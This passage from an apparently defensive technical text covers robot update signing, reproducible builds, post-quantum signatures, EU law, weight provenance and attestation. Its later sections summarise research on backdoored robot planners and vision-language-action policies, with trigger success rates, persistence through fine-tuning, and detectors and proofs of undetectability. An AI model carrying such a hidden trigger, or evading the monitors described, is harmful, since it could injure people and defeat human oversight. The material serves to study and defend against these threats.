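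Uptane's division of labour suits robots well because a humanoid may have dozens of motor controllers that are too simple to check everything. The main computer can do the full check, and each motor controller can do a smaller one. Uptane prohibits over-the-air updates to components that cannot check anything. The standard assumes that an attacker will not control both repositories, or both the main computer and a smaller one in the same vehicle. A maker who puts both repositories under one administrator's account loses much of the benefit of having two.

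### When a thief has one of three keys

Each role in The Update Framework can also require several signatures. Suppose a maker gives keys A, B and C to three people in different offices, and its robots require signatures from any two of the keys. A thief steals key A and signs a harmful file. The robot rejects the file because it has only one valid signature. Signing twice with key A does not help, because the robot counts each key only once.

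The maker can still publish genuine updates with keys B and C. When it discovers the theft, the holders of the root keys sign a new list that removes key A and adds key D. If the thief later steals key B as well, robots with the new list still count only one valid signature. A robot that has spent a year in storage still accepts keys A and B, so it must get the new list before it installs anything else. An attacker who controlled the robot's connection could block the new list, but an expiry date on the old list would reveal the problem.

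The number of required signatures is a compromise between theft and loss. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of theft and a 1% chance of accidental loss in a year, all independent. These figures are invented for the example. The chance that a thief gets at least two of three keys is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 1 in 3,400.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the maker can no longer sign |
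|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 3 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 3% |

Requiring only one of three signatures is more vulnerable to theft than using a single key, because a thief has three chances. Requiring all three makes theft very unlikely, but one lost key can then block an urgent fix. Requiring two of the three protects against both theft and loss much better than a single key does.

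As with redundant valves, the calculation is wrong if one event can affect all the keys. If a tenth of thefts took all three, perhaps because the maker kept them in the same safe, the thief's chance would rise to about 1 in 800. The maker should keep the keys in different buildings, with different people, and preferably in devices from different manufacturers.

If attackers steal enough root keys to meet the threshold, The Update Framework advises assuming that they have taken over the affected machines, because safe recovery is nearly impossible. The maker may then have to send technicians to install new root keys, if the hardware allows it.

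### A valid signature on a harmful file

A signature proves only that someone with the key approved the file, so a signed file can still be unsafe. Malware in a trusted package and compromised build systems are outside the scope of Uptane, which recommends combining it with other tools.

Attackers have got malicious code past signature checks more than once. Stuxnet's developers signed some of its components with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, so Windows accepted them. In 2020, investigators found that attackers had broken into the system that SolarWinds, an American software company, used to build its network management product. The attackers inserted their code during the build, and SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as a normal update. The signature was valid, so checking it did not reveal the attackers' code. SolarWinds told US regulators that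 fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed the update.

Requiring two signatures would not have prevented the SolarWinds attack if both signers had received the same file from the same build system. Signers need a reason to believe that the file matches the source code, and reproducible builds provide one. The maker removes everything that normally varies between builds, such as dates and file order, so that anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets exactly the same file. Two teams can then build the firmware on separate computers and compare hashes. If attackers have changed one of the build systems, the hashes will differ.

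Reproducible builds are practical for large programs. The developers of Tor Browser, a privacy-focused web browser, have used them since 2013, and most packages in the Linux distribution Debian now build reproducibly in tests. The number of attacks they have prevented is harder to measure, since an attacker who knows about the comparison will probably try something else. Comparing builds also cannot reveal harmful code in the source, because both teams' builds will include it.

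Independent approval, in which a second person reviews every change before it enters the source code, is meant to address this, but its record is mixed. In 2024, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program that many Linux systems include. The contributor who planted it had spent about two years earning enough trust to publish releases. Freund noticed only because some logins were taking half a second longer than usual. Review offers little protection if the reviewer has come to trust the author, or if one person can both write and release the code.

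A public log can help a robot's maker discover that someone has stolen its signing key. Every time the maker signs an update, it adds the file's hash to a log that anyone can read and nobody can secretly edit. Robots refuse any update that is not in the log. A thief would therefore have to publish the harmful file's hash, and the maker could find it by comparing the log with its own list of releases. The best evidence for this method comes from website certificates. In 2015, Google found from such logs that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domain without permission.

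A log reveals a theft only if someone reads it, and by then some robots may have installed the file. A delay between logging and installation gives the maker time to react. Releasing an update to a few robots first also helps, as long as those robots work away from people.

These defences work best together. Each of the three key holders could build the firmware independently and sign only if their own hash matches. An attacker would then have to compromise two build systems or get harmful code past the reviewers. But if the separate builds and signatures take six hours, a robot with a flaw that attackers are already exploiting stays vulnerable six hours longer. Most makers should accept that delay, since a rushed update from a compromised build system could affect every robot at once. They should practise the emergency procedure so that the delay does not grow to a week.

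The maker can sign policy weights the same way, but training the same model twice rarely produces identical files, so rebuilding them independently helps much less.

### Robots that outlast their cryptography

An industrial robot may work for 15 years or more, and its update check is reliable only while the signature method remains secure. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could break two widely used methods, RSA and ECDSA, by calculating the maker's private key from the public one, and could then sign any update.

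AI has added a more immediate concern. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have not named the affected algorithms, so a robot's owner cannot tell whether the robot's signatures rely on them. They said that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

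Replacing old signatures is in one way less urgent than replacing old encryption. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them years later, but a forged update is useful only while robots still accept the key, so a maker can prevent the attack by replacing the key in time. However, some robots can't replace it. The NSA warned in December 2026 that firmware signatures and hardware root keys may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The agency expects some equipment to need new hardware.

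From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The rule does not cover ordinary robots, but a robot sold that month could still be working in 2042. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, estimate that new cryptography has historically taken 10 to 20 years to go from a standard to full use. MITRE, a US research organisation, found that vendors were already shipping post-quantum key exchange, which protects connections, but that post-quantum signatures lagged, according to Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*.

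NIST has standardised several post-quantum signatures, which differ in ways that matter for firmware.

| Method | What its security depends on | Main drawback for firmware |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA | Problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions | The mathematics has had less scrutiny than hash functions |
| SLH-DSA | Hash functions | Large signatures and slow signing |
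| LMS and XMSS | Hash functions | The signer must never use any of its one-time keys twice |

ML-DSA signatures are larger than the ones they replace. An RSA-3072 public key and signature are 384 bytes each, while the smallest version of ML-DSA has a 1,312-byte public key and a 2,420-byte signature, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026) of NIST. Two extra kilobytes make no difference to a 100-megabyte firmware file but can matter in a small motor controller. The controller's chip can save space by permanently storing only a 32-byte hash of the public key and receiving the full key with each update.

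In the same week as the joint statement, Anthropic published research that weakened the lattice mathematics behind ML-DSA without producing a practical attack, and described itself as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run, as Otto reports. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another signature method designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was still a candidate and protected no working products. Neither result is a reason to keep using RSA, but both make it risky to build a robot that can use only one new signature method for its whole life.

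Hash-based signatures are a more cautious choice for a root key that nobody can replace. Their security depends on hash functions, which the update process needs anyway. NIST specified LMS and XMSS for software and firmware signing, according to Keyfactor's *Post-Quantum Readiness for IT & Software*. Each LMS or XMSS private key is a large collection of one-time keys. A maker who signed ten files a week for 20 years would need about 10,400 one-time keys, and a common size of LMS key contains 32,768.

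The signer must keep track of which one-time keys it has used. If the signing computer fails and someone restores it from an old backup, it may reuse some of those keys, and an attacker could then forge a signature. SLH-DSA avoids this problem, but its smallest signatures are nearly 8 kilobytes. Firmware root keys typically sign only a limited number of times, and NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists new versions of SLH-DSA, drafted in April 2026, for keys of this kind.

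A maker designing a robot now could store two root keys in it, one for an established signature method and one for a hash-based method, and require valid signatures from both. An attacker would have to break both methods to forge an update. The robot also needs enough spare memory and processing power for a future replacement method. For robots already in use, the owner should ask which signature method each component uses, whether the maker can change it remotely, and when the maker plans to do so. If a component's method cannot be changed, the owner should plan to replace the component or disconnect it from remote updates.

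### What European law requires of makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network, including consumer and industrial robots. It excludes some products that have their own safety rules, such as type-approved road vehicles and medical devices, as well as products made solely for defence. Its duties take effect in two main stages.

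| Starting date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Report exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Meet the security and update requirements for new products |

The reporting duty also applies to robots that makers sold before either date. A maker who learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. For severe incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month after the fuller notification. The Act's preamble includes an example of a severe incident in which an attacker plants malicious code in a maker's update channel. The maker must also inform affected users.

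From December 2027, makers must distribute updates securely and provide security fixes promptly and, in most cases, free of charge. Where feasible, they must separate security fixes from new features, which lets a robot's owner fix a vulnerability without also accepting a change to how the robot walks. Makers must normally support a product for at least five years, or longer if people can reasonably expect to use it longer. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years.

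The Act also makes automatic security updates the default where appropriate, but lets users opt out. According to its preamble, these updates may be unsuitable in industrial settings, where an unexpected restart could interrupt production. The same caution makes sense for a home robot, which could be helping someone out of bed when an update arrives. It should install updates only when it is in a safe state and nobody is depending on it.

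The law does not specify which signature method makers must use or how many people must approve a release. A maker could probably comply with a single signing key, so buyers of strong robots should ask for more than the law requires.

### Trying to install a bad update

An owner or maker can test the update check on one robot taken out of service. The tester should offer it an altered file, an unsigned file, a genuine but outdated version, an expired description and a file with one signature too few. The tester should try each one through every route, including the phone app, the network, removable storage and any service port. The robot should refuse every file, record the attempt and keep its working version. The tester should also write altered firmware directly into the robot's memory and confirm that secure boot keeps the motors unpowered.

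The owner should also confirm that the check is switched on in every robot in the fleet, not just the one under test, because the Polish farms had left theirs off. The maker should be able to produce matching hashes from two independent builds of each release and a log entry for every file it has signed. It should also show the results of a drill in which staff replaced a key as if it had been stolen, including how many robots had not yet received the new one.

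## Protecting model weights and testing for hidden changes

A maker can sign a robot's weight files and put them through the same checks as its firmware. These checks stop an outsider from replacing the files, but they don't help if someone altered the model before the maker signed it, and that kind of tampering is hard to find.

### Why comparing two weight files reveals so little

Engineers can read a changed control program and may spot edits like those that intruders made in the 2026 US campaign, but they cannot read a model's weights. OpenVLA, for example, has about 7 billion weights, and further training can change nearly all of them slightly, whether it is meant to improve the robot or to sabotage it. A long list of differences is therefore normal, and an engineer cannot check the weights one by one, because a single weight has no meaning by itself.

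A maker can instead compare behaviour by giving the old and new versions the same recorded images and instructions, then examining every case where the planned movements differ noticeably. This is worth doing for each release because it catches mistakes and crude tampering, but it covers only the situations in the recordings.

### From base model to robot

Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, warns that robotics companies often don't train their own language models and may rely on a third party with more computing power or more knowledge of a particular job (Patel, 2026, *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*). A robot maker that starts with a base model trained by another organisation should check the publisher's signature, if there is one, and record the file's hash. This is the first entry in a provenance record, a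 signed history of which model, data, code and people produced each file.

Some older weight formats can also contain code that runs when a computer opens the file. Malicious code in a downloaded file could take over the maker's training server before anyone had used the model. Safetensors, a format developed by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, avoids this by storing only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. Many models also come with separate code, which the maker has to review like any other software.

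The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on the maker's own tasks. Access control matters most here, so the maker should limit who can add training data, start a training run or replace the result, and should require a second person to approve each of these actions. Data from robots already in use needs particular care. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot can store the outcome of an attack as if it were legitimate experience. If the maker trains on that data, the next version may learn the behaviour the attack caused.

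Robots have limited memory, so makers often compress the weights by storing each one less precisely. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but only 3.5 gigabytes at half a byte. Compression changes the file, so the signature on the original no longer matches and the maker has to sign the compressed version. The maker also has to test the compressed version, because researchers at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that a language model can behave normally before compression and harmfully afterwards.

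Compressing a model is easier to verify than training one. Two teams that start with the same file, tool and settings can usually produce identical results, so they can compare hashes as they would for firmware.

Before delivery, the maker should sign the complete set of files, including any add-ons to the model and the settings that convert its outputs into movements. The robot should check the signature whenever it loads the weights. If the robot can hash one gigabyte per second, checking a 3.5-gigabyte file adds 3.5 seconds to start-up.

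Encryption at rest keeps the stored file unreadable without a key, which protects the weights if someone steals a disk or a robot that is switched off. A running robot has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an intruder who controls it may still be able to copy them.

| Control | Effect on theft | Effect on alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | None | Helps to trace a bad file, but does not block it |
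| Format that cannot run code | Stops the file from running code that steals other files | Stops the file from taking over the computer, but altered weights still load |
| Signature | None | Reveals any change made after signing |
| Access control | Limits who can copy the weights | Limits who can change the weights or the training data |
| Encryption at rest | Protects stored copies | Little by itself, because anyone with the key can encrypt an altered file |

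Theft can also make sabotage easier, since a thief can experiment on the stolen copy in private.

### What a signature proves about a poisoned model

If someone plants a backdoor before the maker signs the model, the signature is still valid, as it was on the SolarWinds update. The robot will then reject any unsigned change, including one that would remove the backdoor.

Signatures and provenance records become more useful once someone discovers tampering. Suppose a supplier announces in June that intruders altered one of its datasets in January. A robot maker with complete records can list every model trained on that data and every robot that uses one of those models, rather than having to suspect its whole fleet.

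A provenance record is only as reliable as the people and computers that create it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) discusses a stronger option, in which the supplier proves mathematically that it ran an agreed training program correctly. Producing the proof takes much more work than the training itself. The method also doesn't suit a supplier hired for its expertise, because the customer has to specify the training program in advance.

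### Backdoors in robot models

Researchers have built backdoored versions of two kinds of robot model. One is a task planner, a language model that turns a request such as "serve an apple" into a list of steps. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) tested seven of these planners in *MuTRAP*. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reports that the team presented this work and a proposed defence at the 2026 IROS robotics conference. In a demonstration, a physical robot made a cutting motion on a fake hand instead of a plastic apple.

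The planners' main language models were unaltered. The backdoor was in a small add-on that adapted each model to household tasks, so checking the main model's signature would not have revealed it.

The other kind is the vision-language-action model. *BadVLA* (2025) and *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) tested versions of OpenVLA in simulation. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also tested a backdoored model on a physical arm.

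| Study | Ordinary conditions | Hidden condition present |
|---|---|---|
| Al Nahian and colleagues, seven planners | 99.4% to 100% accuracy | Harmful plan in 97.3% to 100% of cases |
| *BadVLA*, simulated arm | 93.3% to 100% task success | 0% to 5% task success |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, simulated arm | 95.2% task success | Hidden behaviour in 86.4% of runs |
| Fu and colleagues, physical arm, two tasks | 17 and 28 successes in 30 runs | 1 success in 30 runs on each task |

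Most of these models would pass an ordinary acceptance test. The altered model on the physical arm might have raised suspicion, because it succeeded in only 17 of 30 runs on the first task, compared with 26 for the unaltered model. But a buyer without the unaltered model for comparison might conclude that the task was difficult.

A maker's own fine-tuning may not erase a backdoor in a downloaded model. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, 5,000 steps of further training on clean data reduced the hidden behaviour only from 86.4% to 73.4%, and part of that drop probably came from the robot becoming worse at handling objects in general. The backdoor in *BadVLA* also survived retraining for new tasks.

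### PROTEA and the problem of false alarms

The Binghamton team's defence, PROTEA, uses a second language model to judge the planner's output (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, *PROTEA*, 2026). It first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. The judge then examines the plan one step at a time, using a running record of what earlier steps have changed. This can reveal harm that no single step shows. For example, throwing away a box is normally harmless, but not if the robot has just put someone's medicine in it.

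To test the defence, the researchers started with 750 ordinary household plans and inserted harmful actions, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The team also tried a simpler method in which the judge read the whole plan at once. The table shows the results for the three judges that did best with the simpler method.

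| Judge | Whole plan: harmful plans caught | Whole plan: alarms that were correct | PROTEA: harmful plans caught | PROTEA: alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these judges, the simpler method caught about as many harmful plans and raised fewer false alarms. When the judges saw one step at a time, they often treated harmless actions, such as turning on a second light, as threats. PROTEA helped the three weaker judges more. One of them, Phi-4, caught only 50.7% of harmful plans with the simpler method. All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, so a current model would probably do better.

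False alarms would be a bigger problem in a home than in the test. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 5% of safe ones. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful, only about one alarm in 500 is genuine, and the owner will soon learn to ignore them. Such a judge may be more useful if it asks for a person's approval only when a plan involves something dangerous, such as a knife, a stove or medicine.

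Altaweel and colleagues did not test PROTEA on the output of a backdoored planner. This gap may matter little for plans like those they tested, because the judge receives only the plan, not the reason it is harmful. But an attacker who knew about the judge could look for harm that it tends to miss. The judge also needs protection from tampering, and it should not share a base model with the planner, because one backdoor could then affect both.

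### Monitoring a policy from the inside

A vision-language-action model produces movements rather than a readable plan, so a judge like PROTEA has no plan to check. Some defences instead monitor the model's internal calculations. They record the normal pattern during trusted runs and raise an alarm when it changes.

Fu and colleagues tested a defence of this kind on two backdoors in simulation. The hidden condition eliminated all task success without the defence, but with it the average loss of success was 7.0% for one backdoor and 2.2% for the other, which had already survived further training on clean data. The defence raised no false alarms in 2,000 ordinary runs for either model. On the physical arm, with the hidden condition present, it increased successes from 1 run in 30 to 15 on the first task and 24 on the second. Compressing the camera images or adding noise to them had almost no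 effect on either backdoor in simulation.

The defence assumes that the hidden condition occupies a small part of the camera image. *TMT* (2026) shows how much that assumption can matter by comparing its own detector with TrustVLA and nine others on tasks that were not used to set up the detectors.

| What the backdoor did | *TMT*: caught | *TMT*: false alarms | TrustVLA: caught | TrustVLA: false alarms |
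|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the task fail | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Sent the robot after a different goal | 83.4% | 8.6% | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| Opened the gripper | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary runs that the detector flagged. The second backdoor is hard to catch because the robot moves smoothly and competently, but towards the wrong goal.

The newer detector's results also depend on a part that has to be tuned after an earlier backdoor incident on a familiar task. Without that part, the detector caught only 15.2% of the gripper cases. Even with it, the alarm came an average of 5.7 planning cycles after the hidden condition appeared. A robot that plans once a second, like the Unitree humanoid described earlier, could have dropped what it was holding long before then.

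*TMT* also reports a way to remove a backdoor. The method raised the success rate when the hidden condition was present from almost nothing to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and ordinary performance changed little. But it needs examples of the hidden condition, which a defender normally doesn't have until after an attack.

These detectors are worth running as an extra layer of protection if the robot's owner or maker can inspect the model's internals, which may not be possible when the model runs on another company's server. None of the detectors is reliable enough to replace the physical limits in the safety controller.

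### What 3,000 successful trials prove

Testing can still show how often a robot fails under ordinary conditions. If it fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a limit with 95% confidence, testers find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 0.1%. At any higher rate, the chance of 3,000 straight successes would have been less than 5%.

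A fleet of 10,000 robots that each do 100 tasks a day performs a million tasks, so even a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. To lower the limit on the failure rate to one in a million, testers would need 3 million trials without a failure. At one minute each, those trials would take one robot more than five and a half years. Simulation is much faster, but it measures the failure rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate on real robots.

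The trials also have to be independent. If testers run 100 scenes 30 times each and the robot does the same thing each time a scene is repeated, the 3,000 runs count as only 100 trials, and the limit is about 3%.

The biggest problem is that the calculation applies only to conditions like those in the tests, and an attacker will choose a backdoor trigger outside those conditions. If the trigger occurs by chance in one trial in a million, 3,000 trials have only a 0.3% chance of including it, but the attacker can produce it at will once the robots are in use. Clean trials are therefore almost no evidence against a backdoor, even though they are good evidence against ordinary faults.

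More varied tests help a little, especially if the testers are independent and nobody outside their team knows the test scenes in advance. Robots in a large fleet also encounter many conditions that no laboratory would test. In the fleet above, a one-in-a-million condition would occur by accident about once a day, so the maker should investigate unexplained movements even when nobody was hurt.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

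Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable however cleverly the tester works. Their definition compares an honestly trained model, *h*, with a backdoored one, *h*′. A test *D* examines a model and either flags it or passes it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

|P(*D* flags *h*′) − P(*D* flags *h*)| is negligible.

For example, if a test flags 2% of honest models, it also flags almost exactly 2% of backdoored ones, so its result doesn't help tell them apart. "Efficient" means that the test's running time stays manageable as the problem gets larger. A search with no time limit might find the backdoor but would take far too long.

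The paper has two main results, both about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

| | What the tester can see | Which models it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | Only the model's answers | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Second result | The weights and the training data | Certain simple networks | Certain mathematical problems are hard, including some about lattices |

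In the first result, the tester cannot find any input for which the original and backdoored models give different answers. The assumption is hard to reject, because anyone who trusts signed updates already relies on it. The paper also shows that this kind of backdoor can survive further training, but the first result does not rule out finding the backdoor by inspecting the weights.

The second result does rule that out, but for a much narrower set of models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A modern robot policy has many layers, and its weights do not follow any known distribution.

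Later work has extended the result to more complex models. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), one approach covers a class of neural networks and language models but relies on cryptography that is far from practical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports a formal guarantee for modern image classifiers, with experiments on two common designs. Image classifiers are still much simpler than robot policies, but given this progress, makers should not assume that access to the weights will always be enough to find a backdoor.

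Defenders have better prospects against attackers who can only corrupt the training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training data. It proves that if the attacker's examples were enough to teach the model the hidden condition, a defender with as many labelled examples could reconstruct the condition by teaching it to another model. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof.

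The defender still has to get those examples, which the weights don't provide. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or interferes with training in other ways. Someone who controls the training computer is therefore more dangerous than an outsider who contributes bad data, so that computer needs the strictest access rules.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

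A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one method, which adds random noise to each input so that an input prepared by an attacker no longer triggers the backdoor. The method works only if there is a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it, and too much noise makes the model useless.

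Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor from a model without detecting it. Whether this works depends on the structure of the correct answers, not on the model the attacker supplied.

For example, suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, but the defender doesn't know the multiplier. To find the answer for 4, the defender picks a random number, say 10, adds it to 4, and asks the model about 14 and 10. The model answers 42 and 30, and the difference, 12, is the answer for 4. The defender never asks about 4, so a backdoor that responds only to 4 has no effect. In the full method, each question looks random by itself, and the defender can repeat the process with other random numbers in case one answer is wrong.

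The correct movement for a robot has no such simple relationship to its camera image. Adding a random image to a picture of a kitchen and then subtracting the resulting movements would not give the correct movement. The method might work for small calculations inside a robot, but it cannot remove hidden changes from a whole policy.

For now, a maker has to rely on controlling who can influence the model, and on the safety controller to limit the harm if that fails. The maker should also run the available detectors, because they can catch some of the backdoors that researchers have built, and a real attacker's backdoor may be no more sophisticated than those.

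### Following one weight file back to its source

To test these controls, an auditor can pick a robot at random and compute the hash of every file its policy uses. The maker should be able to match each hash to a signed release, then trace that release back through compression and fine-tuning to the base model and each dataset. The records should name the people who approved each step. A second team should be able to repeat the compression and get the same file.

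The auditor should then try to load an altered weight file, an unsigned add-on and changed settings onto a test robot, which should reject all three. Someone with an ordinary staff account should not be able to replace a dataset or a finished model acting alone. The weights should not be readable from a disk removed from the robot.

The maker should also check whether its testers can find backdoors. An independent team can prepare several copies of a model, add a harmless hidden behaviour, such as a pause, to some of them, and give them all to the people who approve releases without saying which were changed. The number of altered copies those people find measures the maker's ability to detect backdoors better than any number of tests that find nothing, though only for the kinds of backdoor the team tried.

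## Proving remotely what software a robot is running

An auditor can take one robot out of service and hash its files, but the owner of 10,000 robots needs each one to report its software in a way an intruder cannot fake. In attestation, a device sends another party cryptographic evidence of what software it has loaded. This lets someone elsewhere check the robot's software, while secure boot only stops the robot itself from loading bad software. Attestation can also reveal robots that missed an update, like the controllers at the Polish wind and solar farms whose firmware was too old to check signatures.

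### How a robot measures itself

Attestation starts from a root of trust, a small piece of hardware or unchangeable code that everyone has to rely on because nothing else checks it. In a robot, this could be start-up code fixed in the main processor together with a security chip such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The chip holds a private key that never leaves it and a register that software cannot set directly. Software can only update the register by the rule

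new = H(old ‖ measurement),

where H is a hash function, the measurement is the hash of a component, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The register returns to its starting value, R₀, only when the robot restarts.

Each stage of start-up measures the next component before running it. The table shows what happens in a robot with four components if someone has altered only the motor firmware.

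| Step | Register afterwards | With altered motor firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code measures the bootloader, m₁ | R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ m₁) | No change |
| Bootloader measures the operating system, m₂ | R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ m₂) | No change |
| Operating system measures the motor firmware, m₃ | R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ m₃) | m₃ and R₃ change |
| Operating system measures the policy, m₄ | R₄ = H(R₃ ‖ m₄) | m₄ stays the same, but R₄ changes |

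An altered operating system could record false values for the motor firmware and the policy, but the bootloader would already have recorded the altered operating system, and no later step can erase that record. To restore the expected R₄, an intruder would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash, which nobody knows how to do with a sound hash function.

R₄ alone shows that something changed, but not what. The robot therefore also keeps a log of the four measurements. The log can be stored in ordinary memory, because anyone who receives it can recompute R₄ from it and check that the result matches the value in the chip.

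The policy takes longest to measure. An uncompressed 7-billion-parameter policy is a 14 GB file, which takes 7 seconds to hash at 2 GB/s. The robot has to hash the file anyway to check its signature, and it can use the same hash for the measurement.

Slow storage can make this much worse. In *AMORT-V1*, Das, Agendia and colleagues (2026) hashed a complete installation of OpenPLC, an open-source industrial controller, on five small computers. The 355 MB took 0.39 seconds when the files were already in memory and 8.4 seconds when they were not. At the same rates, the 14 GB policy would take about 15 seconds from memory or five and a half minutes from storage, though data in one large file usually loads faster than data split across many, and that test used 6,239 files.

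### The challenge and the reply

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, named the parties to this exchange in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023).

| Role | What it does | In a robot fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The robot |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce evidence | The maker of the security chip |
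| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The robot's maker |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence | A separate checking service |
| Relying Party | Acts on the verdict | The fleet server |

A check then goes as follows:

1. The verifier sends the robot a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The security chip signs the nonce together with R₄.
3. The robot returns the signed reply and the log.
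4. The verifier checks the signature, the chip's certificate and the nonce.
5. It recomputes R₄ from the log and compares each measurement with the approved values.
6. It sends a signed result to the fleet server.

Without the nonce, an intruder could save a good reply and send it again after altering the robot.

In the example, the verifier finds that m₃ matches no approved motor firmware. The fleet server should then refuse to give the robot new tasks, new weights or the key to any encrypted weights. It should also keep the robot's recordings out of the training data and stop confirming to lifts and doors that the robot can be trusted. It should not cut the robot's power automatically. Li, Wang and Zhang point out in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* that crashing the program, the usual response to a detected violation, is unacceptable where late computation can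 cause physical harm.

If a robot still hasn't replied after a few attempts, the fleet server needs to treat the missing reply like a bad one. Otherwise, an intruder could avoid the check by blocking it. Robots also lose their connection when nobody has tampered with them, so the server needs a rule for how long a robot may keep working without a successful check.

### Evidence that is genuine but too old

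A nonce proves that the chip signed the reply recently, but the measurements in the reply may be old. A robot that has run for three weeks may be reporting what it loaded three weeks ago.

Even frequent measurements can be too old for a quick decision. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) studied an emergency vehicle that asks a roadside computer for a green light. The computer must show that its software is intact before it may grant the request. Their system either gives permission or refuses it for one of three reasons: the software failed the check, the evidence was stale, or the decision came too late. Every situation they examined looked workable when they considered only the vehicle's distance and speed. When they included the measured behaviour of real security hardware, only three-quarters were workable,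 and stale evidence caused every failure.

The same problem could arise when a delivery robot asks a building to open a door. If the robot is 6 metres away and moving at 1.5 m/s, the building has 4 seconds to decide. Suppose the building accepts evidence up to 4 seconds old and takes half a second to decide. If the robot produces new evidence every 10 seconds, the evidence will be recent enough for only 35% of requests made at random times. If it produces new evidence every 3 seconds, every request can succeed. Nikou and colleagues similarly found that the interval between measurements mattered about as much as a fivefold change in delays, and an owner can change the interval without buying new hardware.

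A robot can also carry a signed result from the verifier and present it at each door. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to using a passport. It works when the verifier is out of reach, but the result may stay valid for a while after someone has altered the robot.

### Changes after the software has loaded

If an intruder changes a program in memory after start-up, the register stays the same. At Petro Rabigh, where disconnecting the power erased the evidence, a measurement at the next start-up would probably have looked normal. *Privadome* (2022), which describes a delivery drone that attests its software, acknowledges this gap in its prototype.

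Runtime attestation records what a program does while it runs. In its most common form, control-flow attestation, the device logs the jumps a program makes from one piece of code to another. A verifier then checks whether the approved program could have taken that path. This can catch an intruder who makes approved code run in an unapproved order, which a hash of the code cannot. But *HPCCFA* (2026) warns that a verifier may reject valid behaviour if its permitted paths come only from observed normal runs.

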